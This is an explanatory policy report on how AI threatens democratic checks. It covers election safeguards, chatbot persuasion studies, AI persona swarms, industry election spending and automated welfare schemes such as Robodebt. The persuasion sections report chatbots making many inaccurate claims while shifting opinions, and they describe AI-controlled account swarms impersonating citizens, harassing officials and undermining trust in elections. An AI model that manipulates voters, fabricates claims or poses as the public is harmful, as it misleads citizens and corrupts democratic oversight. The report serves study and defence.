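*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, treats governing as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens send information and demands to institutions by voting, suing, protesting or commenting on proposed rules. In the processing stage, legislators, judges and officials turn these into decisions. In the feedback stage, institutions publish and explain their decisions, so that people can challenge them and adjust what they do next.

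AI can break the links between the stages even if each message is honest. Suppose a ministry verifies the identity of everyone who comments on a proposed rule, and no comment is fraudulent. The ministry might still take a long, well-argued comment as a sign that the writer cares about the subject and understands it. Once AI can write such comments for anyone, the ministry may misread public opinion.

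The paper describes seven ways in which the loop can fail. Some correspond to questions in the audit:

| Threat model | What goes wrong | Closest audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on a few similar models draw on a narrower range of arguments | None |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants make people's existing views harder to revise | None |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions exceed what officials can read | Speed |
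| Epistemic flood | Plausible material spreads faster than anyone can check and correct it | Speed and sight |
| Unauditable authority | Overseers can't reconstruct how AI systems reached their decisions, or review so many | Sight and speed |
| Normative centralisation | Governments import a developer's values along with its model | None |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | Refusal |

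The three threats with no match show a limit of the audit. It tests whether an institution can restrain somebody, on the assumption that citizens can form their own views about when it should. A country could do well on all six questions even if its voters relied on one company's model to learn what the problems were.

The audit covers who enforces a check's decisions and who pays for the check, which none of the seven threat models addresses directly. This is probably because the audit assumes an opponent, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mostly study what happens as AI spreads through institutions, whether or not anyone is attacking them.

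They argue that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but the evidence is uneven. Congestion certainly happens, even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections. The case for power concentration relies more on analogy. States funded by oil revenue instead of broad taxes tend to be less accountable, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' work might become less accountable too.

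Their closest counterpart to the audit is a proposal for Institutional Safety Levels, which would set compulsory safeguards for a public body according to what it uses AI to do. If a court went from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations, it would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records and have a human approve each decision. The levels mainly govern a public body's own use of AI, but a court that used none could still be heavily exposed to a government that did.

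### A worked example

Marenia is an invented republic whose head of government commands the police and plans to automate most ministries. Nobody else in the country has AI as capable as the government's.

Citizens vote on paper and volunteers count the ballots in public, but the interior ministry keeps the electoral roll. The legislature funds itself and the electoral commission and can meet within a day, but it depends on ministers for information. The constitution protects the courts' budget, but a challenge to a decree usually takes four months. Newspapers get a third of their income from government advertising and most of their best stories from officials. Members' dues fund the unions, which must give two weeks' notice of a strike. The audit office reports once a year, cannot inspect the ministries' AI systems and gets its money from the finance ministry.

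With the head of government as the threat, the scores might look like this:

| Check | Refusal | Staff | Speed | Sight | Enforcement | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Auditors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Courts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Press | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Elections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Unions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
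| Legislature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The civil service is the most exposed check, because automation would remove the officials who might object, stall or leak. The auditors are nearly as exposed, but mostly because of weaknesses they already have. Marenia could address those weaknesses this year by giving the auditors a protected budget and access to the AI systems, but more funding would not enable an automated ministry to refuse an order.

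The press and the courts have the same total for almost opposite reasons. A newspaper can publish within hours, but a government that could read everyone's messages would soon find the paper's sources. The courts have secure funding and can demand documents, but they are slow and need the police to enforce their rulings.

A high score does not mean an attack is likely. Marenia's newspapers score lower than its auditors, but V-Dem's record suggests that a hostile government would probably attack the newspapers, which would be a reason to protect them first.

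### When the threat is a company

If the threat comes from the company that supplies the ministries' AI and runs Marenia's most popular online platform, the staffing question becomes whether people are safe because the company lacks the staff to watch, sue or lobby them all.

| Check | Refusal | Staff | Speed | Sight | Enforcement | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
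| Unions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Legislature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Auditors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Courts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Elections | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Civil service | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The civil service drops from most exposed to least, because the company can't sack officials and needs their signatures on its contracts. The press becomes the most exposed, because newspapers depend on the company's platform for readers and advertising, and Marenia's freedom of information law covers ministries but not private firms. The legislature moves from least exposed to third most exposed, since it can vote down a decree in a day but may need a year to pass a law regulating the company. Courts can enforce their rulings more easily because the police answer to the state.

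An alliance between the two would be worse than either alone. Giving each check the higher of its two scores on every question produces totals of at least 8 out of 12, with the civil service at 11.

### How far to trust the scores

The totals look more precise than they are. Weighting every question equally is a choice, and other weights change the ranking. In the first table, doubling the weight of refusal ties unions with the courts at 8 points. Doubling the weight of enforcement instead raises the courts to 9 and leaves unions at 6, tied with the legislature as the least exposed. Another auditor could also reasonably set many of the scores one point higher or lower, which would be enough to reorder the middle of the table.

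Total scores can also mislead because a strength in one area often doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Secure funding does little for a court if nobody obeys its rulings. Every check in the first table has at least one score of 2, so if a single serious weakness is enough to defeat a check, all seven are equally exposed. Looking for the 2s in each row is usually more useful than comparing totals.

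The checks also depend on one another, which a table of separate rows doesn't show. Marenia's legislature looks the safest against the head of government, but it needs officials to carry out its decisions. If automation removed those officials, the newspapers would also lose most of their sources. An auditor can allow for some of this dependence by assuming the most exposed check has already failed and rescoring the others.

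It is harder to deal with the lack of any record of a hostile government using highly capable AI. Researchers could score countries as they were just before past declines, without looking at what happened next, and then see whether the checks with the worst scores fell first. This would fairly test the questions about speed, sight, enforcement and money. Researchers would learn much less about refusal and staffing, because none of those governments could replace most of its officials with machines.

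Simulation might help with the rest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using AI agents to represent citizens and institutions, for example to find out how many submissions a ministry can receive before it can no longer tell what the public wants. They acknowledge that such simulations inherit the biases of the underlying models. This is a particular problem for the question about refusal, since a model playing a police officer may be much more or less obedient than a real officer.

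## Protecting elections

An election has six stages: setting the rules and keeping the electoral roll, campaigning, voting, counting, settling any disputes over the result, and the winner taking office. A government or company with much better AI than everyone else would have different ways to interfere at each stage. A safeguard that works at one stage may be useless at another, so an honest count doesn't help voters whom a ministry removed from the roll months earlier.

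### Rules and registration

An incumbent with a legislative majority can redraw districts, move deadlines and decide what identification voters must show. AI could help the incumbent choose by simulating thousands of possible rules and picking those that look neutral but would reduce the opposition's vote the most.

The voter roll may be an easier target, since officials need only a technical-sounding reason to remove a name. Software that compares long lists produces many false matches, because among millions of people, many share a name and date of birth. In *One Person, One Vote*, Sharad Goel and colleagues (2020) studied Crosscheck, a programme American states used to find people registered in more than one state. They estimated that one of its proposed purging strategies would block about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Better AI could make fewer such mistakes,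 but officials could still search only opposition districts or accept weaker matches there.

Time and publicity are the main defences against wrongful removal from the voter rolls. American federal law bars states from systematically purging their rolls in the last 90 days before a federal election, which gives people time to find and reverse mistakes. Officials should also have to notify everyone they remove and publish the number of removals by district, so that parties and reporters can look for a pattern. A voter who still finds her name missing on election day needs a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count once they confirm she is eligible.

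An independent commission is a better choice than an interior ministry to keep the voter roll, but governments can weaken or capture one, as they have in many of the countries where V-Dem's data show democracy declining. In 2023 India's parliament gave the government a majority on the panel that selects election commissioners by replacing the chief justice with a cabinet minister. Vacancies can also stop a commission from doing its job. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, needs four of its six members to act and fell to three in the spring of 2025. Campaign committees kept filing their reports, but the FEC could no longer open investigations or impose fines. A commission's independence therefore depends on how its members are appointed and how it is funded. If a company supplies its software, the commission also needs staff who can check that software.

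### What chatbots do to opinions

Once the campaign begins, the most obvious new tool is a chatbot that can argue with each voter separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test so far. The researchers had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

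Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to rely on facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims did not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

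In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for real candidates. Participants in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump one moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now. The chatbots were more persuasive about policy than about personality. In all three countries studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

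In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, randomly matching participants with an AI system or a human without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

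| Experiment | Participants | Shift straight after (0–100 scale) | Shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in Britain | 9.4 points on average; an estimated 15.9 for the most persuasive set-up | 36–42% after one month (one model) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland, about 500 in Massachusetts | 2–3 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland, over 10 on a Massachusetts ballot measure | About a third after one month |
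| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 in Britain (opinion experiments only) | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI, 0.4 for humans, after 5–10 months |

The 2026 experiments also suggest that AI's advantage comes from how much and how fast it writes. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

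*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The tailoring result fits the British results, but the interaction result doesn't, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

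### Why a campaign is different

People in these experiments were paid to take part and spent several minutes talking with a chatbot. The typical political conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns get that much attention from an undecided voter, who can close the window and who also hears from the other side, friends and the news. People may also change their minds more easily about a policy they have hardly considered than about a vote for president, which would help explain why opinions shifted more on the Massachusetts ballot measure than on the American presidential race.

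Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding this from them. The effects are also larger than those of ordinary political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai put at less than one percentage point of the vote.

How much a candidate's chatbot changes the vote depends heavily on how many voters use it. Suppose 5% of voters talk to it, each moves three points towards the candidate, and each point on the scale equals roughly a point of vote share. The candidate gains 0.15 points. If the conversations take place a month before the election and a third of the effect survives, the gain is 0.05 points, or 2,500 votes out of five million. That could decide a very close race, but few others. The estimate would change if people talked about politics with the same assistant every week, but no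 experiment has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Evidence from real elections is mostly about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 deepfakes from elections in 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. Both findings concern material that people could see and report, so they are weak evidence about private conversations with chatbots, which leave much less trace and were the most persuasive method in the experiments. Researchers have also had little time to study the American midterms of November 2026.

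### Coordinated AI personas

A campaign, a company or a foreign state could also use AI to imitate the public. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories and need little supervision. The accounts pursue a shared goal in different words and adapt to people's responses. Each could sound like a different person, whereas older botnets could often be spotted because they posted the same text at the same time.

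AI swarms might make a fringe position look popular in several communities at once, and people are often influenced by what others seem to think. Swarms could also harass a candidate or an election official until she quits. Schroeder and colleagues warn that they could spread doubt about an electoral commission until voters accept a postponed election or the rejection of a certified result, which would help an incumbent who expects to lose.

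Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their main historical example gives some reason for doubt. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large human-operated campaign on Twitter. About 1% of users received 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that cost and slow human work limited the campaign, and that AI would ease both limits. But AI would not make it more useful to reach people who already agree with a message.

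They want platforms to look for suspicious coordination without judging whether posts are true, and independent auditors to check the detectors. They also suggest letting people prove they are human while posting anonymously. They acknowledge that attackers will learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements, which makes detectors more likely to flag real ones. A government that controlled the detector could then dismiss a protest as a swarm. Several bodies, including researchers outside the state, should therefore share the detection work, and anyone who loses an account should be able to appeal.

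### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors can also influence elections by paying for advertisements. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. These committees file reports with the FEC, and most of the figures below come from journalists' analyses of those reports or from the groups themselves.

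The two largest political networks focused on AI want different laws. Leading the Future wants a national framework for AI in place of separate state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

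NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

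The biggest direct fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI regulation law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June. In South Carolina, committees linked to the industry spent heavily on the Republican senator Darline Graham, but she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, put that spending at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million for Leading the Future's side.

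Both networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and a well-funded advertising campaign can matter more. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, a news site, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Individual donors gave far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, roughly $224 million of it in Texas, where Republicans lost almost every statewide race.

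So the industry could not buy the result it wanted in a general election that went against its preferred party. Its spending may still have helped it, because a legislator who watched Bores lose might avoid sponsoring an AI bill, and election results wouldn't show that effect. Public First spends for the opposite purpose, but its spending also means that an AI company helps choose the people who will regulate it.

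### Disclosure, equal access and deepfake laws

Because committees had to file disclosure reports in 2026, journalists could tell voters who was paying for the advertisements against Bores, and several Democratic candidates made the industry's money a campaign issue. But the filings have gaps. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS. The network also includes a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

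Campaign finance rules are also hard to apply to help that isn't money. American law bars companies from giving free services to federal candidates, but it is much less clear how that ban applies to a company that quietly adjusts its public chatbot to favour one of them. Election law could require developers to publish the instructions and training goals that govern how their models discuss candidates, and let outside testers check them before the vote. Strict rules also have drawbacks. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the European Union in 2025, when new transparency rules took effect, and both small and large parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

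Equal access to campaign tools would work like the free airtime many countries give to parties. A developer that sold political services to one party would have to offer them to its rivals on the same terms. This would help most if the best persuasive AI stayed expensive or exclusive, but the evidence on whether it will is mixed. In the 2025 British experiments, a small open model with extra training for persuasion did as well as one version of GPT-4o. Equal access also would not limit the supplier's own power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for, even if every party can use them.

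Deepfake laws are the most popular remedy and probably the weakest of the three. South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigning for the 90 days before a vote. California also tried to ban deceptive deepfakes, but a federal court struck down two of its laws in 2025 after a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged them. Parody and criticism of politicians are part of contestation, and a broad ban gives officials a reason to remove them just before an election. These laws also don't cover the accurate but one-sided arguments that persuaded people in the experiments. Labels may do little as well. In research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

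It is easier to defend a narrower law that bans knowingly giving voters false information about how, when or whether to vote. Such a law would cover the best-known American case. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a consultant sent thousands of the state's voters a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice suggested they save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

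### Voting and counting

On election day, an attacker with strong AI could make many more such calls, or break into the electronic lists that polling stations use to check voters in. Printed copies of those lists would let staff keep checking voters in. Paper ballots are even more useful, because an attacker who alters the counting software cannot change marks on paper in a sealed box.

Paper ballots still have to be checked by people. A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample of ballots and has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a winner who actually lost. With a 5% limit, an audit of a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it.

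The simplest kind of risk-limiting audit is a ballot-polling audit, in which officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye. The best-known method is BRAVO, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012. Suppose machines report that Ana beat Ben by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with a score of 1. Each ballot for Ana multiplies it by 1.1 (her reported share divided by one half), and each ballot for Ben multiplies it by 0.9. They stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit.

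If the race was really a tie, the two multipliers average 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. A result in probability theory then guarantees that its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If Ben really won, the chance is even lower. The score will usually stay small, so the auditors will count every ballot by hand.

If the reported result is correct and the margin is *m* (0.1 for ten points), the logarithm of the score rises by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average. It has to rise by ln(1/risk limit) altogether, so the expected sample is

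*n* ≈ 2 ln(1/risk limit) / *m*²

At a 5% limit this gives 599 ballots for a ten-point margin and 14,979 for two points. The fuller formula for BRAVO, which allows for the score overshooting its target on the last ballot, gives 608 and 15,027, so the rule of thumb is accurate to within 2%. These are averages, and an audit with an unlucky sample can require many more ballots.

The sample size for an audit hardly depends on how many people voted, so in a large election with a clear winner, auditors need to check only a small share of the ballots. Close races require much larger samples, because halving the margin quadruples the sample size. In Georgia in 2020, Biden's margin was about a quarter of a percentage point. The formula calls for around a million ballots, and officials chose to count all five million by hand.

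A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. Auditors check each sampled ballot against the machine's own record of that ballot, and as the margin *m* shrinks, the sample grows with 1/*m* instead of 1/*m*². If they find no errors, a standard version needs about 62 ballots for a ten-point margin and 311 for a two-point margin. The method requires machines that keep a separate record of every ballot, and many places don't have them. Colorado, which ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, mostly uses this method.

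Audits of paper ballots are among the safeguards least exposed to AI, because better software skills don't let anyone change a ballot that observers have watched all day. An incumbent would have to tamper with the paper or target the people involved instead. Some American voters choose on a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and an audit cannot detect a ballot that the machine printed wrongly. In 2019 researchers from the University of Michigan held a mock election at public libraries in Ann Arbor, using machines that changed one choice on every printout. Only 6.6% of participants told a poll worker. Marking ballots by hand avoids most of this problem. Officials can also roll dice in public to choose the random sample, as Colorado does, so that nobody can know in advance which ballots auditors will check.

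### Disputes, and Romania's annulled election

An audit can settle who got the most votes, but it cannot say whether the campaign was fair. Romania faced that problem in 2024.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits, and he had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence summaries that described coordinated TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to influencers and cyberattacks on election systems. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI.

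There were real grounds for concern, because a candidate who reports no spending while others pay to promote him has hidden information that voters are entitled to. But the public saw only summaries of the intelligence, and nobody showed how many votes the campaign had changed. The news site Snoop then reported that tax investigators had found that money from the National Liberal Party, which was in government at the time, funded one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. The party said that others had hijacked a neutral campaign it had paid for.

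The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, issued a report in January 2025 on courts annulling elections. It accepted that courts may need this power, but only in exceptional cases and as a last resort. It also said courts should not rely on classified intelligence alone, because parties and voters cannot check it.

By that standard the Romanian decision was badly flawed. Georgescu had no proper chance to answer the evidence, and the court did not explain why a smaller remedy, such as a short delay and a rapid public investigation, would not have been enough. The rerun in May 2025 counts partly in the decision's favour, because opponents of the governing parties could still compete and win. George Simion, another nationalist critic of the establishment, won 41% in the first round and then lost to the independent Nicușor Dan by about 46% to 54%. But in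 March election officials had barred Georgescu from standing, so people who had voted for him could not do so again.

A safeguard blocks contestation when people in power can use it to remove a challenger on evidence that the challenger cannot test. AI makes this danger worse because it makes fake accounts cheap, including those used to frame a rival. If bots supporting a candidate are enough to annul an election, a party that expects to lose can pay for bots that support its opponent. A court should therefore hold a hearing before it decides, and annul the election only if published evidence proves that the candidate was involved or that the interference probably changed the result. Any rerun should follow quickly and include everyone who stood before, except a candidate found responsible in a fair hearing.

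### The handover

A leader who has lost the election, the audit and the court case can still make it hard for the winner to govern. After the American presidential election of 2020, the official responsible for recognising the apparent winner took more than two weeks to do so, and Biden's team had no access to government departments until then. A 2022 law removed much of that discretion. If no candidate has conceded within five days of the election, more than one candidate can receive transition help.

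A government that ran on AI would need a rule for handing its systems over to the next government. An outgoing leader who kept the administrator accounts could lock the new ministers out, delete records of what the systems had done, or leave secret instructions in the systems. The law could make those accounts expire on the day the term ends and have the electoral commission or a court hold the credentials for the next government. The commission should test the transfer before the election, while nobody knows who will win.

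## Keeping courts able to hear cases and enforce rulings

Giving a court the credentials to a government's AI systems helps only if the court can act in time and others obey its rulings. To succeed against a ministry or a company, a citizen must learn that it has harmed her, show that she has standing (a legal right to bring the case), obtain evidence, get a ruling while it can still make a difference, and see the loser comply. A powerful opponent can defeat her challenge by blocking any one of these steps.

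AI can make every step harder. An automated decision may come without reasons, and the system behind it may be a state secret or a company's trade secret. The courts may be too backlogged to hear the case, or software may carry out the decision before a judge reviews it. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands have already faced most of these problems with systems much simpler than today's AI.

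### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt would count her as earning A$500 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income while on benefits. If she couldn't explain the discrepancy, the government would demand repayment.

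Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging income might be unlawful, because the rules required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), which approved the final settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

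Some victims won their cases early. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed officials' decisions, began to question averaging in 2016, according to a minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On 8 March 2017, the law professor Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, gave the first of five reasoned decisions against averaging. The department neither appealed nor changed course. An appeal would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, so the department kept the problem out of the news by accepting each defeat. Each ruling helped almost nobody except the person who had brought the case, and the scheme ran for two years and eight months after Carney's first decision.

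The government stopped using averaging in November 2019. That month, lawyers filed a class action, and the Federal Court declared a debt invalid in a separate test case run by a legal aid body. A settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. The victims' lawyers had never seen many of them. These documents supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Administrators expect to make the last payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

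The budget package behind Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's eventual cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The inquiry that produced the decisive evidence was an opposition election promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The courts stopped the scheme, but victims got the full evidence only after voters changed the government.

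### Two Dutch cases

The courts contributed to the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used a self-learning model to select applications for checks, and the Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that the authority had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. Parents often couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some received their own files with many pages blacked out.

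Many parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court in these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Its chair later apologised. The pressure to correct the problem came mainly from a persistent lawyer, two journalists and two members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

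A lower Dutch court handled SyRI (System Risk Indication) much better. The system combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities had used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups sued in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. None of them had to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused, because Dutch law lets associations sue to defend a general interest.

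The Dutch government refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, saying that fraudsters would learn to avoid it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The secrecy counted against the government because the judges could not check whether the intrusion was justified. The government didn't appeal, and it stopped using the system.

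| System | People affected | Time to correction | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | Over four years to stop; thirteen to the last expected payment | Federal Court cases, then a royal commission |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Over a decade; compensation still under way in 2025 | A lawyer, the press and parliament; the top court changed its position late |
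| SyRI | No reliable count, because the state did not notify people individually | Under two years from lawsuit to ruling | A district court, after associations and a union sued |

### Standing and secrecy

SyRI's opponents would have found it harder to sue in the United States, where plaintiffs usually have to show a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not sue over government surveillance. They feared that the government was intercepting their calls but could not prove it because the surveillance was secret.

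AI could create more harms that victims can't identify from their own cases. A tax office that audited opposition donors slightly more often than other people might harm thousands of them, but no individual donor would know why they had been audited, because the pattern would appear only in the records of the whole system. Legislators can help by requiring agencies to tell people when software has contributed to a decision about them, and by letting associations sue on their behalf. Large companies need this help less, since they usually know what a government has done to them and can afford to sue, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the US Department of War.

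Once a case begins, the operator may claim that its software is a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, after an automated credit assessment prevented an Austrian from getting a phone contract costing ten euros a month. He was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the system had used his data. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much he can see. This compromise is sensible if the judge can understand what the company hands over.

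### When filings outgrow the court

Suppose a court can decide 10,000 cases a year and receives 9,000. AI then makes complaints so easy to write that filings rise by half, to 13,500. The court now falls behind by 3,500 cases a year. If it started with no backlog, 7,000 cases are waiting after two years. At 10,000 decisions a year, the court needs about eight months to decide them all before it reaches a new case.

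The delay would long outlast the surge. If filings fell back to 9,000 a year, the court would have room for only 1,000 old cases a year and would need seven years to clear the backlog. If longer documents also added 10% to the work on each case, the court could decide only about 9,100 cases a year, and the wait after two years would be almost twelve months.

Delay usually benefits whoever is already acting. Robodebt reached an average of about 8,000 new people a month, so another eight months would have added more than 60,000. The court in the example could hear urgent challenges first. If these made up 5% of filings, they would hardly wait at all, and other cases would wait about nine months instead of eight and a half. But somebody would have to decide which cases were urgent, and AI would help every litigant argue that their case was urgent.

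Courts are seeing more cases, though it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from AI. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For years, about 11% involved people representing themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%, and there were 41,490 such cases, up from an earlier average of 23,210. By mid-2025 these cases generated 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A detector found AI-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026.

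However, self-represented cases took no longer to finish, and total filings were only about 14% above their earlier average. Federal courts have more work, but the increase is much smaller than the surge in the example.

AI seems to have helped people start cases more than win them. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that courts dismissed 61.1% of self-represented complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints that didn't. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law but did not win more often. They were also more likely to come from people who appeared to be suing for the first time, which is evidence that a few serial litigants aren't behind most of them.

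Neither study can show that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law could also have sent more people to court. It adds that AI detectors are unreliable, especially for people writing in a second language. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, an official at the National Center for State Courts said that filings by self-represented people also rose during the Great Recession.

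Part of the increase that Cohen-Sasson found may have causes other than AI. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. But only 13.9% of the later free-form complaints in the two categories he examined showed signs of AI drafting beyond the level expected by chance. If those categories are typical, AI-written complaints account for less than half of the increase, even if nobody would have filed them without AI. AI could still have prompted other cases without drafting the complaint, for instance by telling someone that she had a claim.

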